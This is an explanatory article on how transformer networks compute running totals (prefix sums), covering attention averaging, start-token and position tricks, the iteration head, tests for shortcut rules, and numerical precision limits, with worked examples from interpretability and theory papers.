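# Prefix sums in transformers: how running totals are computed and located inside the network

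## What is a prefix sum, and which parts of a transformer could compute it?

The prefix sum of a sequence of numbers, also called the running total or cumulative sum, gives at each position the total of all the numbers up to and including that position. A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's language models, and mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how such networks compute their outputs. Prefix sums are a good small problem for this research because a programmer can compute them with one short loop, while a transformer has no loop that steps through the sequence and can combine different positions only by taking a weighted average.

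For a sequence x_1, x_2, ..., x_n, the total at position i is s_i = x_1 + ... + x_i. For example, the numbers 0, +1, −3, +2, +1, +1 have the totals 0, 1, −2, 0, 1, 2. The order of the first i numbers doesn't affect s_i, so any shuffle of these six numbers still ends at 2. Changing one number shifts every total from that position onward by the same amount. If −3 becomes −1, the totals become 0, 1, 0, 2, 3, 4, with the first two unchanged and the rest 2 higher.

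### Sign, exact total and remainder

Researchers set the task in three versions, which differ in the answer that the model has to give at each position.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 0 | +1 | −3 | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| Total | 0 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Sign of the total | zero | positive | negative | zero | positive | positive |
| Total modulo 17 | 0 | 1 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
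| Total modulo 2 (parity) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the sign version, the task is only to determine whether the total is negative, zero or positive. In 2023, interpretability researchers analyzed a one-layer transformer trained on this task.

In the exact version, the output must be the integer itself. The number of possible answers grows with the length of the sequence. For example, if each input is an integer from −3 to +3, a sequence of n numbers has 6n + 1 possible final totals. *Transformers as Transducers* (2024), a theoretical paper, constructs the exact prefix sum from attention layers for whole numbers from 0 to n − 1, with every total capped at n − 1.

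The modular version replaces each running total with its remainder after division by some number p, so there are always p possible answers, however long the sequence is. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025), a study of abrupt improvements during training, used this version with sequences of 16 integers and p = 17. When p = 2, the remainder gives the total's parity, meaning whether it is odd or even.

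The exact total determines the other two answers, but it can't be recovered from either of them unless the range is small. For example, a total known to lie between −8 and 8 can be recovered from its remainder modulo 17. The versions also differ in how much error they tolerate. If the total is 40, a model that is off by one still gets the sign right but gets the parity wrong. A mechanism that works for the sign may therefore be useless for parity, and a finding about one version does not carry over to another without further argument.

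*Counting Like Transformers* (2024) defines a small programming language, C-RASP, whose counting operation returns the number of positions j ≤ i at which some condition holds. This count is the prefix sum of a sequence that has a 1 where the condition holds and a 0 where it fails. One of the language's example programs counts the opening and closing brackets so far and compares the two counts. Subtracting the closing count from the opening count gives a prefix sum over +1s and −1s. A string of brackets is well formed if this sum never drops below zero and ends at zero, so the sign version of the task is enough to check it.

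The number of characters so far in a line of text is also a prefix sum, in which each chunk of text contributes its length. In a simple grid world, where an agent steps left, steps right or stays put, the prefix sum of the moves gives the agent's position as long as it hits no wall. In the theoretical construction in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022), the first attention layer computes this sum. Addition can also be replaced by any operation for which grouping does not matter, such as performing one rearrangement of objects after another. Computer scientists call this general form a scan.

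### The parts of a transformer

A transformer receives its input as tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary; in the example each integer can be one token. An embedding table turns every token into a vector, and the network usually adds information about the token's position. From then on the model keeps one vector per position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream and compare it to a communication channel: every layer reads from it and adds its own output back in. A standard layer has two halves, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update of a residual stream h as

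h′ = h + Attention(h), then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′),

leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation. The residual stream is thus a running sum as well, but over layers at one position. A prefix sum runs over positions, and nothing in the two equations produces it automatically.

Attention consists of several parallel heads. For each position i, a head computes a query vector from the residual stream at that position. For each position j that it may read, it computes a key vector and a value vector. The score for j is the dot product of query i and key j, divided by the square root of the vectors' dimension. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results, which gives positive weights that add up to one. The head multiplies each value vector by its weight, adds up the products, multiplies the sum by another matrix, and adds the result to the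 residual stream at position i.

Suppose a head at position 3 of the example reads the numbers 0, +1 and −3 with scores 0, 0 and 0.69. The weights are about 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, so the weighted average is about −1.25. Equal scores would give the plain average, −2/3, which also differs from the total, −2. The main obstacle for attention here is that it produces averages instead of sums. *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (2026) describes a hand-built transformer in which one head averages over the prefix and the MLP after it recovers the sum.

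Elhage and colleagues split an attention head into two circuits. The QK circuit, made of the query and key matrices, determines which positions the head reads. The OV circuit, made of the value and output matrices, determines what the head copies from those positions. The split is useful because, with the attention weights held fixed, the head's output is a linear function of the vectors it reads, and a sum is also a linear function. If a head seems to help with running totals, an analyst can therefore check separately whether the QK circuit spreads attention over the whole prefix and whether the OV circuit carries the size and sign of each number.

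The choice of readable positions is not left to training. In a causal transformer, the kind that generates text, a mask restricts position i to positions 1 to i. *Rethinking Attention with Performers* (2020) describes the mask in terms of the attention matrix, which has a row for each reading position and a column for each position that the head might read: every entry outside the lower triangle becomes zero. Row 3 has nonzero entries only in columns 1, 2 and 3, and those are exactly the positions over which s_3 runs. The architecture supplies the "prefix" in prefix sum for free. (The Performers paper also uses prefix sums in a quite different role, as a fast way to calculate attention itself. That is a matter of engineering and has no bearing on whether a trained model adds up its inputs.)

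The same MLP acts on the vector at each position independently. It maps the vector to a longer one, applies a nonlinear function to every entry, and maps the result back to the original length. In the original transformer the nonlinear function was ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A unit that applies ReLU to a total therefore outputs zero unless the total is positive, and a few such units are enough to distinguish negative, zero and positive totals when the totals are whole numbers.

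After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the final vector at each position into logits, one score per possible answer, and a softmax converts the logits into probabilities. The sign version needs three logits at each position. Because the residual stream is a sum of everything the layers have written to it, a researcher can split a logit into contributions from individual heads and MLPs, except for the final rescaling.

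### One pass over all positions instead of a loop

Attention is the only one of these parts that moves information between positions. The embedding, the MLP and the unembedding each handle one position at a time. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a zero-layer transformer, which embeds a token and immediately unembeds it, so it can predict the next token only from the present one. Adding MLPs would not let it use earlier tokens. Changing the 0 at the start of the example to −3 makes all six totals negative (−3, −2, −5, −3, −2, −1). In a model without attention, the vectors at positions 2 to 6 would not change, so neither would the answers there.

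A recurrent program instead holds a single number in memory and adds x_i to it at step i, so that s_i = s_{i−1} + x_i. Six numbers take six steps, and each step after the first needs the result of the one before. A transformer processes all positions of a given sequence at once, and the number of sequential steps depends on its layers, not on the length of the input. A head at position 6 can read what earlier layers have computed at positions 1 to 6, but not the total that its own layer is computing at position 5. A model with one attention layer must therefore collect the whole prefix in a single step, separately at every position.

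*Parallel Prefix Sum (Scan) with CUDA* (Harris, Sengupta and Owens, 2007) cites the computer scientist Guy Blelloch's view that prefix sums are a good example of a computation that seems inherently sequential but can be done in parallel. A parallel scan combines neighbouring blocks that double in length each round, so it computes all the totals for n numbers in about log2(n) rounds, or four rounds for 16 numbers and ten for 1,024. In a deeper transformer, successive attention layers could in principle carry out these rounds.

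A transformer can also recover the loop by writing its totals down. The model in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* receives all 16 numbers and a separator, then outputs the 16 totals one at a time, and each total becomes a token it can attend to. According to the paper's attention map, the trained model attends to the relevant input number and to the previous total in its own output. Each step then needs only one addition modulo 17. This pattern closely fits the recurrent rule, though an attention map is only suggestive evidence because it shows where a head attends, not what the network does with the result. The pattern is also not evidence about a model that must output s_i at position i with no earlier totals written down.

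### Why the task suits interpretability

Researchers study how a network works internally by reading and changing its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on a given input. A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to read some quantity, such as s_i, from the activations. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of the model with the same activation from another run, to see whether the output changes accordingly. Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero, to an average, or to its value on another, randomly chosen input.

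All of these methods work better when the researcher knows what to look for. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, argue that progress in interpretability is hard to judge because for most tasks nobody knows the correct algorithm, so a proposed mechanism may be real or may merely look plausible. They therefore studied multi-digit addition and subtraction, where the right answers and the hard cases are known, and they discarded several explanations that failed their controls. In one test on a five-digit addition model, they kept the 48 of 152 components in their explanation and replaced the outputs of the others with averages. The model retained 94 per cent of its accuracy, compared with none when they kept a random set of 48 components. Under a harsher ablation, the model retained 62 per cent with the 48 components they had identified.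 Written addition is related to a running total but is not one. The rule they use to combine carries from digit to digit gives the same result however the steps are grouped, so the carries form a scan.

Running totals offer even more to check, because every position has its own correct answer and intermediate quantities. For example, a claim that a certain head outputs the running mean, s_i / i, is wrong unless the head's output at position 3 of the example encodes −2/3 and changes to encode 0 when the input −3 is replaced with −1.

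Knowing the correct answers is not enough to identify the algorithm, as Quirke and colleagues concede for their own task, because a trained model may follow a valid procedure that no human would have written. An invalid procedure can also produce correct outputs. In the example, a rule that ignores the past and reports the sign of the current number is right at five of the six positions and fails only at +2, where the total is zero.

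## When does a correct answer show that the model has used the whole sequence?

Six hand-picked numbers are a poor test of a rule that reports only the sign of the current number. For random sequences, we can calculate exactly how often the rule is right by counting cases, and its success rate depends heavily on the version of the task.

### How far shortcuts get on the sign task

In a sequence of nine independent steps, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, the final total s_9 is odd. It is therefore never zero, and the model only has to classify it as positive or negative. The percentages below are calculated for idealised rules, not measured on a trained model.

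Suppose a rule uses the sign of the last token as its answer for the sign of the total, s_9. If the last step is +1, then s_9 = s_8 + 1, which is positive whenever s_8 is zero or more. The first eight steps sum to zero in 70 of their 256 possible arrangements, and the other 186 split evenly between positive and negative totals. The rule is right in 70 + 93 = 163 of 256 cases, or 63.7 per cent. By symmetry, the figure is the same when the last step is −1.

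A rule that ignores the last two tokens and returns the sign of s_7 fails only when s_7 is +1 or −1 and both remaining steps go the other way. The total after seven steps is +1 or −1 in 70 of 128 arrangements, and the last two steps both oppose it a quarter of the time, so the rule is wrong in 13.7 per cent of cases and right in 86.3 per cent. Reading the eighth token as well would not help, because the rule would have to guess whenever s_8 is zero. Half of those guesses would be wrong, so the error rate would still be 13.7 per cent.

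With 99 steps, a rule that uses only the last token is right 54 per cent of the time, but a rule that ignores the last two tokens is right 96 per cent of the time. Longer test sequences therefore make it easier to detect a model that uses too few tokens, but harder to detect one that misses only a few.

A rule that always ignores one particular token can be right on at most 86.3 per cent of random nine-step sequences. A score of 95 per cent at that length is therefore evidence that every token has some influence, but the same score on 99 steps is not. Perfect accuracy on all 512 nine-step sequences would prove that each token affects the output on at least some of them, though not necessarily on all. A correct program can ignore the last two steps when the total after seven is +3, because they cannot change its sign.

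*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure called sensitivity. The sensitivity of a yes-or-no function on a string of bits is the number of bits that would change the answer if flipped one at a time. The paper's majority function asks whether a string has more 1s than 0s, which for an odd number of ±1 steps is equivalent to asking whether the final total is positive. Only nearly balanced strings have nonzero sensitivity. For nine bits, the paper's formula gives 252 strings out of 512 on which flipping any one of five bits reverses the answer. On the other 260, no single flip changes it. Average sensitivity for majority grows roughly with the square root of the length, whereas every input to the parity function has sensitivity equal to its full length.

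### Why a modular sum leaves no room for shortcuts

Let x_1, ..., x_n be independent, each uniform over the p possible remainders, and suppose a model computing their total modulo p does not use x_j. If the other tokens sum to c, the correct answer is c + x_j modulo p. For any fixed values of the other tokens, x_j is still uniform, so the correct answer is too. Therefore, no rule based on some or all of the other tokens can be right more often than 1 time in p.

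| Tokens used, out of 9 | Sign of the total, ±1 steps | Parity of the total, random 0s and 1s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.7% | 50% |
| 3 | 71.5% | 50% |
| 5 | 78.5% | 50% |
| 7 | 86.3% | 50% |
| 8 | 86.3% | 50% |
| 9 | 100% | 100% |

The table gives the best possible accuracy in each case. On parity, a model that uses eight of the nine tokens does no better than one that uses none.

The argument also covers a model that uses the whole sequence on some inputs and misses a token on others, provided that whether it misses the token does not depend on the token's value. The model is still at chance on the inputs where it misses a token. With p = 17, a model that scores 99 per cent must therefore have used every token on at least 98.9 per cent of the sequences.

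If some remainders are more common than others, a model that ignores a token can guess its value more accurately. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, for example, chooses its inputs so that no two consecutive totals are equal, which excludes steps of zero. If the other 16 remainders are equally likely, the highest accuracy a model can reach without one token rises from 1/17 to 1/16. That difference is small, but if 95 per cent of the steps were zero, a model could ignore a token and still be right 95 per cent of the time.

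The same reasoning applies when the model must output the exact total. Without x_j, its accuracy can be no higher than the probability of that token's most common value, which is 1/7 for integers drawn evenly from −3 to +3 and 1/2 for steps of ±1. Exact totals also help identify the missing token, because a model that adds everything except x_j is wrong by exactly x_j.

Even on a modular sum, high accuracy shows only that the answer depends on every token, which is also true of a lookup table of memorised sequences. To rule out memorisation, the test sequences must be new to the model, and there must be too many possible sequences for it to have seen most of them in training.

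### What changes when earlier answers are visible

The independence proof assumes that the model sees the inputs and nothing else. In many experiments the model also sees its earlier answers, and then the proof no longer applies. Write y_i for the total that appears in the text at step i, which may or may not equal the true total s_i. If y_{i−1} is correct, the model can apply the one-step rule of a recurrent program,

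y_i = y_{i−1} + x_i

When the earlier running totals are in the context, the model can compute the next one by adding the current number to the previous total (modulo p, if the task is modular). This takes only two tokens whether the sequence has 16 numbers or 1,000, so perfect accuracy in this format is no evidence that the model can combine the whole prefix in one pass.

Training usually supplies the correct earlier answers even if the model would have got them wrong, a practice called teacher forcing. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, point out that these answers can let a model fit later ones by trivial means, which they call the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. In their example, a model must find the path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a given endpoint.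 Given the first few nodes of the correct path, it can look up each next node in the list of edges without working out which branch leads to the endpoint. It then fails at the first branch when it has to produce the path alone.

Running totals don't have this problem. The first total is the first input and no step requires looking ahead, so the one-step rule is a correct algorithm.

If the model is scored with correct earlier answers supplied, a mistake at step 5 makes only that answer wrong, but if it continues from its own output, the one-step rule carries the mistake into every later total. Bachmann and Nagarajan give the standard estimate that if each step fails with probability ε, a whole answer of L tokens is right with probability of about (1 − ε)^L. By this estimate, a model with an error rate of 1 per cent gets 85 per cent of lists of 16 totals fully correct, but only 13 per cent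 of lists of 200.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in large language models. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned an integer from −99 to 99 to common five-letter words. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its value and added it to a running sum, with its earlier answers still in the conversation. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But when answering without intermediate reasoning, Qwen3-32B, the best model in the experiment, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

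The researchers then replaced a chosen share of the earlier answers with wrong ones. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose, even in models with more than 200 billion parameters. Accuracy stayed stable in Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering, and their written reasoning did not refer to the earlier answers. The drop in accuracy shows that visible answers influence the models' output, but it doesn't by itself show that the models follow the one-step rule. To show that, a researcher would have to check whether the new total equals the false earlier total plus the new number.

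In a separate test, Sinha and colleagues gave the models several words in a single turn and asked for the sum of their values without intermediate reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two of the largest openly available models of 2025, could not reliably handle more than six words. Written reasoning raised the limit considerably. Some of the difficulty may come from looking up the values, but the gap is still a reason not to compare scores across formats.

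### The iteration head

Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024), in *Iteration Head*, looked inside small transformers trained with visible earlier answers. Each training example listed the inputs x_1 to x_L, a marker for the end of the input, and then the states s_1 to s_L. The model learned one of three update rules:

- In binary copying, the new state is simply the current input.
- In parity, the new state is s_{t−1} + x_t modulo 2, a prefix sum modulo 2.
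- In polynomial iteration, the new state is s_{t−1} · x_t + 1 modulo 11, so the order of the inputs matters.

Polynomial iteration is a useful contrast to a modular sum, in which no input can erase the effect of earlier ones. The starting state is 0, so the formula always gives s_1 = 1 and the first input never matters. Any later input of 0 also resets the state to 1, erasing the effect of every input before it.

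Cabannes and colleagues first worked out by hand how a two-layer transformer could carry out any such rule. Suppose there are five inputs, so the end marker is at position 6 (not counting an opening token that names the task). To write s_3, the model works from position 8, which holds s_2.

1. The attention head in the first layer finds the end marker and copies its position, 6.
2. The first MLP computes 8 − 6 + 1 = 3, the index of the input it needs.
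3. The attention head in the second layer attends to position 3 and copies x_3.
4. The residual stream at position 8 already holds s_2, because s_2 is the token there. The second MLP combines it with x_3 to give s_3.

This pattern, called an iteration head, attends to one input at a time and does not average over the prefix. Only the last step depends on the update rule.

To see whether training finds this circuit, they trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer and vectors of 128 numbers on sequences of 1 to 32 inputs. They drew 1,024 random training sequences for each length. For binary inputs of length 8, these would include about 98 per cent of all possible sequences, so a model could score well on the test by memorizing them. The share is below 2 per cent at length 16 and negligible at length 32.

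The trained models' attention maps matched the design. On parity sequences with 29 inputs, the first head attended to the end marker whenever the model was writing a state, and the second head attended to the matching input. This pattern hardly changed with the input values. Interventions on the attention give stronger evidence. Accuracy remained perfect when Cabannes and colleagues removed every attention route except the ones in the design. Accuracy fell almost to chance when they removed either the first head's attention to the end marker or the second head's attention to the matching input.

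They also tested the claim that only the last step depends on the task. They trained a model on copying, froze everything except the second MLP, and retrained that MLP on parity. The model reached 100 per cent on parity in fewer than 20 passes through the data. This is consistent with attention fetching the two numbers and the MLP combining them, although in other runs the second head's value and output matrices and the unembedding helped combine them.

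Transformers can also solve parity in other ways. A one-layer transformer, which cannot contain the two-layer circuit, also learned to write correct parity states. With smaller vectors, some models attended only to every second input, apparently because the first layer had already copied each input to its neighbour. Cabannes and colleagues also note that a model can solve parity without written states, by giving all inputs equal attention and using an MLP to reduce the result modulo 2. On sequences of up to 32 bits, a network with vectors of only 32 numbers did better when it answered directly than when it wrote out the states.

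### Checks that expose shortcuts

Better test sequences can reveal much of what average accuracy misses. One test uses pairs of sequences that differ in a single early token. For example, the nine steps +1, +1, −1, +1, −1, +1, −1, +1, −1 have a total of +1, and changing the first step to −1 makes the total −1. A model that ignores the first token gives the same answer to both sequences, so it gets exactly one right. If a pair counts only when both answers are correct, this model scores zero, although it could score 86 per cent on random sequences. In the sign task, the totals must be close to zero for the changed token to affect the correct answer. In a modular sum, any change to a token's remainder changes the correct answer.

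When earlier totals are visible, a researcher who changes an early input has to decide whether to update those totals too. If they stay the same, a model that uses the one-step rule, adding the current input to the previous total, gives the same answer as before, while a model that adds up all the inputs changes its answer. The reverse test raises only y_{i−1} by 3, and a model that uses the one-step rule then gives a next total that is 3 higher.

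Reordering the inputs tests whether their order affects the final answer, which it should not. Five steps of +1 followed by four of −1 have a total of +1, and so does the same sequence backwards. The last-token rule gets the first version wrong and the reversed version right, while the rule that ignores the last two tokens does the opposite. Only the final answers should agree, because reordering changes the running totals. A model that always answers "positive" would also pass, so this test needs to be combined with pairs whose correct answers differ.

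Scoring near-zero totals separately shows where a rule earns its accuracy. For nine random steps, the two shortcuts give these results:

| Final total | Share of sequences | Last token only | Last two tokens ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 | 49.2% | 55.6% | 72.2% |
| ±3 | 32.8% | 66.7% | 100% |
| ±5 | 14.1% | 77.8% | 100% |
| ±7 | 3.5% | 88.9% | 100% |
| ±9 | 0.4% | 100% | 100% |

The rule that ignores two tokens makes all its errors in the first row. A low score there doesn't prove that a model missed tokens, because a model that reads everything but computes the total imprecisely would also fail when the total is near zero. The single-token pairs help distinguish these explanations. A model that misses one particular token fails consistently when that token changes, but not when others do.

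Researchers should also report accuracy for each position. The last-token rule is always right at position 1, where the total is the last token, and right 75 per cent of the time at position 3, so an average over positions overstates how well it works. On sums modulo 17, a model that uses only the most recent eight inputs would be perfect up to position 8 and at chance from position 9. Its average over 16 positions would be 53 per cent, which could be mistaken for being right about half the time at every position. If the model writes out its totals, two curves are more informative than one. Sinha and colleagues report both the share of runs with no mistake so far and the share of individual updates that are correct, even if the total being updated was wrong. A model that makes one early mistake and then adds correctly does badly on the first measure and well on the second.

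## How can attention, which takes averages, produce a sum?

An attention head that gives every readable token the same score outputs the running mean. Suppose position i can read i tokens and each has the score c. The softmax gives each token the weight e^c / (i · e^c) = 1/i, whatever c is. If the head copies each token's number, its output at position i is

(1/i) · x_1 + ... + (1/i) · x_i = s_i / i

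Such a head is easy to build by hand. In *The Transformer Cookbook*, a collection of hand-made transformer components, Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025) set the head's query and key matrices to zero, so all scores are zero.

For the example sequence 0, +1, −3, +2, +1, +1, the running means are 0, 1/2, −2/3, 0, 1/5, 1/3. Each mean has the same sign as the running sum, because dividing by a positive number doesn't change the sign. The running mean is therefore enough for the sign version of the task, and a one-layer model could in principle answer directly from it.

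Averaging loses the size of the total. The sequences 1, 1, 2 and 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2 have totals of 4 and 8, but both have a mean of 4/3. Both sequences also end in 2, so a one-layer model with equal attention and no information about position produces identical vectors at the two final positions, and no MLP can give them different answers. More layers would separate this pair, because the means at the earlier positions differ, but they would not help with a sequence of identical tokens. Any average of identical vectors is the same vector, so 1 and 1, 1, 1 have the same final vector at every layer.

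Multiplying the running mean by a constant gives the correct sum at only one position. A head that outputs six times the mean gives the correct total at position 6 but twice the correct total at position 3. A constant is enough if the model only has to give the final total of fixed-length sequences. It also works in a parallel scan, where each average covers two blocks and a factor of 2 restores their sum. A prefix sum computed in one step needs a different factor at every position.

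*Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers* (2023) gives the same constraint as the reason a standard transformer fails to count cells of one colour in a grid. If every matching cell had an attention weight of 1, the weights would add up to the count. Softmax instead makes the weights add up to 1, however many cells match.

### How a start token reveals the position

Turning a mean into a total requires the number of tokens averaged. Many transformers place a fixed start token before the input, and this token can be used to encode that count. Suppose the start token counts as the number 0, and the head also copies a second quantity that is 1 at the start token and 0 everywhere else. At position i, the head then averages over i + 1 tokens and outputs both s_i / (i + 1) and 1 / (i + 1).

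| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Running mean | 0 | 1/2 | −2/3 | 0 | 1/5 | 1/3 |
| Mean including the start token | 0 | 1/3 | −1/2 | 0 | 1/6 | 2/7 |
| Weight of the start token | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/5 | 1/6 | 1/7 |

Dividing the third row by the fourth gives the exact total. The sequences 1, 1, 2 and 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2 now produce different pairs, (1, 1/4) and (8/7, 1/7).

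A position encoding, which adds information about each token's place to its vector, can do the same job. Yang and colleagues show that even an encoding that alternates between −1 and +1 is enough. Its running mean is −1 at the first position and between −1/3 and 0 at all later ones, so an MLP can mark the first position. Another attention layer then averages this mark to get 1/i at position i.

### Multiplying the mean by the position

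To get the total from the mean and the reciprocal of the position, the model still has to divide the mean by the reciprocal. An MLP with ReLU units can only compute piecewise linear functions, so it can't multiply or divide two variables exactly. It can approximate both operations, but the number of units it needs depends on the range of the inputs.

The reciprocal is the harder part because its values get closer together as the position grows. The reciprocals of positions 1 and 2 differ by 1/2, while those of 999 and 1,000 differ by about one millionth. Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) met this problem in *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, where the related task is to count how often the last token occurs in a sequence of length n. In one of their constructions, a head attends only to copies of that token, and the MLP has to invert 1/x to recover the count. They prove that a ReLU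 MLP needs a width proportional to n to do this precisely enough to distinguish all the counts. A reciprocal also appears in a construction in *Counting in Small Transformers* (2024), where a head divides its attention equally among a start token and k copies of a symbol. The start token's weight is 1/(k + 1), so it falls as the count rises.

If a position encoding supplies i itself, the MLP only has to multiply. Yang and colleagues do this with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. Near zero, GELU(z) is approximately z/2 + z²/√(2π). In the expression

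√(π/2) · [GELU(x + y) − GELU(x) − GELU(y)]

the linear terms cancel and the squares leave approximately xy. The error is at most (|x| + |y|)³ / 4, so x and y must be small.

At the last position of the example, the mean is 1/3, the position is 6 and the total is 2. The MLP can first shrink the inputs, multiplying the mean by 0.3 and the position by 1/60, so that both become 0.1. It then divides their approximate product by 0.3 × 1/60 = 0.005 to undo the shrinking. The answer is 1.98, which rounds to the correct total. At position 60 with the same mean, the total is 20, but the same weights give 13.9, because the shrunken position is now 1 and GELU is no longer close to its approximation. Shrinking the inputs further would extend the range, but it would also magnify any numerical error when the MLP scales the result back up.

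### Using attention to look up the total

The construction in *Transformers as Transducers* uses a second attention layer to find the position whose index equals the total and copy that index, which avoids both division and multiplication in the MLP. Positions run from 0 to n − 1, with an extra default position before them that works like a start token. The total up to position i is p_i. The inputs are whole numbers from 0 to n − 1, and the network stores each divided by n.

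1. The first attention layer averages over the default position and positions 0 to i, which gives p_i / ((i + 2) · n).
2. The second layer gives each position j the score (2 · p_i · j − j²) / ((i + 2) · n²).
3. Position i attends only to the position with the highest score and copies its index, stored as j / n.

The score 2 · p_i · j − j² equals p_i² − (j − p_i)², so it is highest when j = p_i. The network doesn't have to compute p_i separately. The query contains p_i / ((i + 2) · n) from the first layer and 1/(i + 2) from the position encoding, while the key contains j/n and (j/n)². Their dot product gives the score with both terms multiplied by the unwanted factor 1/(i + 2), which makes all the scores smaller without changing which one is highest.

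Suppose the inputs are 1, 0, 2, 0, 1, 0, so n = 6. The total at position 2 is 3, and the first layer outputs 3 / (4 × 6) = 0.125. Before division by 4 × 36 = 144, the scores in the second layer are:

| Position j | default (−1) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 · 3 · j − j² | −7 | 0 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 5 |

Position 3 has the highest score, so position 2 copies the index 3.

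The same lookup can give an answer modulo m if every position j also stores j modulo m. The second layer can then copy that remainder instead of j. *Transformers as Transducers* uses this to compute running totals modulo any fixed m. For m = 3, its program counts the 1s and the 2s separately, looks up the remainder of each count, and combines the two remainders.

Totals above n − 1 have no matching position, so the construction caps them. Negative totals have no matching position either, but a programmer could work around this by adding up the positive and negative numbers separately. In the running example, the positive numbers sum to 5 and the absolute values of the negative numbers sum to 3, both within the cap of 5 for n = 6.

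The second layer also has no causal mask. In the worked case, position 2 has to read position 3, which a causal transformer cannot do. For sequences of 0s and 1s, this problem does not arise if the start token has index 0 and the inputs start at index 1. The count up to position i is then at most i, so the matching position is always visible.

The last limit is that the construction uses average-hard attention, which gives all the weight to the highest score and splits it only between exact ties. Ordinary softmax spreads the weight almost evenly when scores are this close together. In the example, it gives position 3 a weight of 14.8 per cent, barely above the 14.3 per cent that equal attention over seven positions would give. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 raises the weight to 99.8 per cent. But the gap between the best score and the next is only 1 / ((i + 2) · n²), so towards the end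 of a long sequence the multiplier must grow at least as fast as n³. Yang and colleagues point out that rounding can help, since softmax becomes exactly hard once the smaller weights round to zero.

### Why long sequences need more precision

All these methods start from the running mean, in which neighbouring totals differ by only 1/i at position i. The gap is 1/6 at position 6 and 1/1,000 at position 1,000. An error larger than half the gap can make one total look like the next, and slightly unequal attention weights are enough to cause one.

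For the sign version, the model must distinguish means of −1/i, 0 and 1/i. Fixed thresholds at ±1/(2N) do this at every position up to N. The correct logit can be the highest by a very small margin, so the model may give the right answer little more probability than the others. A confident answer needs larger weights. The comparison that Yang and colleagues build from two ReLU units rises from 0 to 1 over an interval of width ε, so it needs weights of size 1/ε. These weights must be 1,000 for a mean of 0.001 to count as fully positive.

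Parity is much harder to compute from the mean. With inputs of 0 and 1, parity at position i switches every time the mean rises by 1/i. At position 1,000, it switches 1,000 times as the mean goes from 0 to 1, so a single ReLU layer needs roughly 1,000 units to compute it from the mean. The means at which parity switches also depend on the position, so the MLP must take the position into account.

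Number formats set another limit. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in large language models, neighbouring numbers between 1/2 and 1 are 1/256 apart. If 700 of 1,000 inputs are 1s, the mean is 0.7, and the means for about four consecutive totals round to the same value. The spacing is much finer near zero, so means of −0.001 and 0.001 remain distinct. Rounding the mean therefore affects the sign far less than the exact total.

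Adding layers does not by itself solve the problem. Yang and colleagues cite a 2020 theorem by Michael Hahn about transformers whose position encodings are bounded and whose MLPs and normalisation steps can amplify differences only by a limited factor. In these transformers, changing one input symbol changes any activation by at most an amount proportional to 1/n. Yehudai and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for counting a given token. With vectors of fixed size, the network must amplify differences more strongly as the sequence grows. They also find that counting gets harder when the vocabulary has more symbols than the vectors have dimensions, because the symbols' vectors then overlap. This need not affect a prefix sum, because a head can map every symbol to its number along a single direction.

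Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, prove a related result for language models. They compare a sequence with a copy that repeats the last token once more. As the sequences get longer, the model's final vectors for the two become arbitrarily close, provided that information about relative position fades with distance. Once the difference is too small for the number format to represent, the model must give the same answer for both. They also asked Gemini 1.5 to add up long strings of 1s. For strings of about 100 or more, it often answered 100. They suggest that the model was making a rough estimate instead of counting. The answers fit that explanation, but they don't show whether the vectors had become indistinguishable or the model had learned to guess round numbers.

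### What layer normalisation and the direct path change

Layer normalisation subtracts the average of a vector's entries and divides the result by their standard deviation, which removes any scale factor the entries share. The mean at position i differs from the total s_i only by a factor of 1/(i + 1). Suppose a vector has the four entries s_i/(i + 1), 1/(i + 1) and their negatives. For a total of 2 at position 6, these are 2/7, 1/7, −2/7 and −1/7. Normalisation turns them into 1.265, 0.632, −1.265 and −0.632. A total of 2 at position 60 gives the same four numbers, since only the ratio between the entries matters. Yang and colleagues call this representation a layer-norm hash.

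The hash gives each total its own vector regardless of position, but the vectors get closer together as the total grows. The second entry falls from 0.632 to 0.447 between totals of 2 and 3, but only from 0.0353 to 0.0345 between 40 and 41. The size of the total now limits the precision, instead of the length of the sequence.

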